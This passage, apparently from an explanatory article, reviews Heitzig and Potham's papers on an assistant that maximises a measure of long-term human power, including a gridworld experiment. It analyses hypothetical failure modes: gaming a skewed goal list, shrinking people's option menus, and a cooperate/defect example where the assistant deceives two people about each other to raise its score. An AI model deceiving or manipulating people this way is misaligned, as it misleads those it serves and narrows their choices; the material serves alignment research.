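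But someone might prefer one of the other routes because it goes through a park. The metric would reflect this preference only if "arrive on time, by way of the park" were among the possible goals and the state recorded the route. Heitzig and Potham also describe a version in which every possible continuation of events counts as a goal, which would protect the park route without anyone having to list it.

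Heitzig and Potham warn that a list of goals can include many more variations of some goals than of others, which distorts the sum and leaves room for manipulation. If the list has a separate goal for each of 30 kinds of tea but only one for going outside, an assistant can gain more by improving access to the tea cupboard than by unlocking the front door.

### The warnings in the papers

Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in their approach. They worry, among other things, that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behavior, and lead to wishful thinking. If the assistant's model used β = 4 for a person whose β is 3, the 100-option menu would appear to give 3.7 bits instead of 1.5. The difference would be an estimator artifact, since the person would not have changed. The menu result, however, holds even when the model is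 exactly right.

Another concern is *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts, as with the automatic archiving of newsletters described earlier. Heitzig and Potham suggest that counterfactual questions could help. For the newsletters, this would mean asking what the person would have done with each issue if the assistant had left it alone.

They also warn that the assistant might give people false beliefs about each other. An earlier version of the work, by Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, gives an example with two people who can each cooperate or defect. Each person has one goal, and their chance of reaching it depends on what both of them do:

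| What they do | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A person who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, which succeeds one time in three, than by defecting, which succeeds one time in six. If the assistant convinces both people that the other will defect, both cooperate and each succeeds three times in four. With correct beliefs, they would settle into a pattern where one always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in three.

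The assistant's combined score for several people gives most weight to those with the least power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the score favors the least powerful. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the deception raises P from −3.32 to −1.83. In this example both people do what the assistant wants because they are wrong about each other. Heitzig and Potham consider it unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total power.

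To discourage deception, both papers suggest adding a regularizer, a term in the assistant's objective that would penalize differences between what people believe about each other's behavior and what the assistant's model predicts. Heitzig and Potham add that this would encourage the assistant to share its model with people. But if the model is wrong, the penalty would reward the assistant for convincing people of the model's false predictions. It also wouldn't affect the incentive to shorten menus, because shortening a menu involves no false beliefs.

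A separate proposal to limit dependence would have the assistant plan as if it might stop working at any time. This should discourage it from leaving people unable to manage without it, and could count against a default that made people forget how to find the other options.

Heitzig and Potham also consider using the metric to constrain an assistant that has some other objective, by forbidding actions that reduce long-term human power. The assistant would then get no reward for raising power, but the constraint would still allow it to cut the menu from 100 options to 19, because that raises power in the example.

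### Proofs, toy models and one gridworld

The 2026 paper is theoretical. It proves results about small invented situations such as the menu and describes some further behaviors, including manipulating beliefs, as hypotheses without formal analysis. It leaves scalable estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper, which does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

The only experiment is in the 2025 version. A simulated person in a small gridworld was stuck behind a locked door, and a robot could move around on the person's side. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal and did not know which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

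The experiment shows that an assistant can open up new possibilities without knowing what someone wants, but it doesn't test whether the assistant would narrow anyone's choices or habits. The robot had no list of options it could shorten. Heitzig and Potham also trained the model of the person first and held it fixed while the robot learned, so the robot could not gain by changing how the person behaved.
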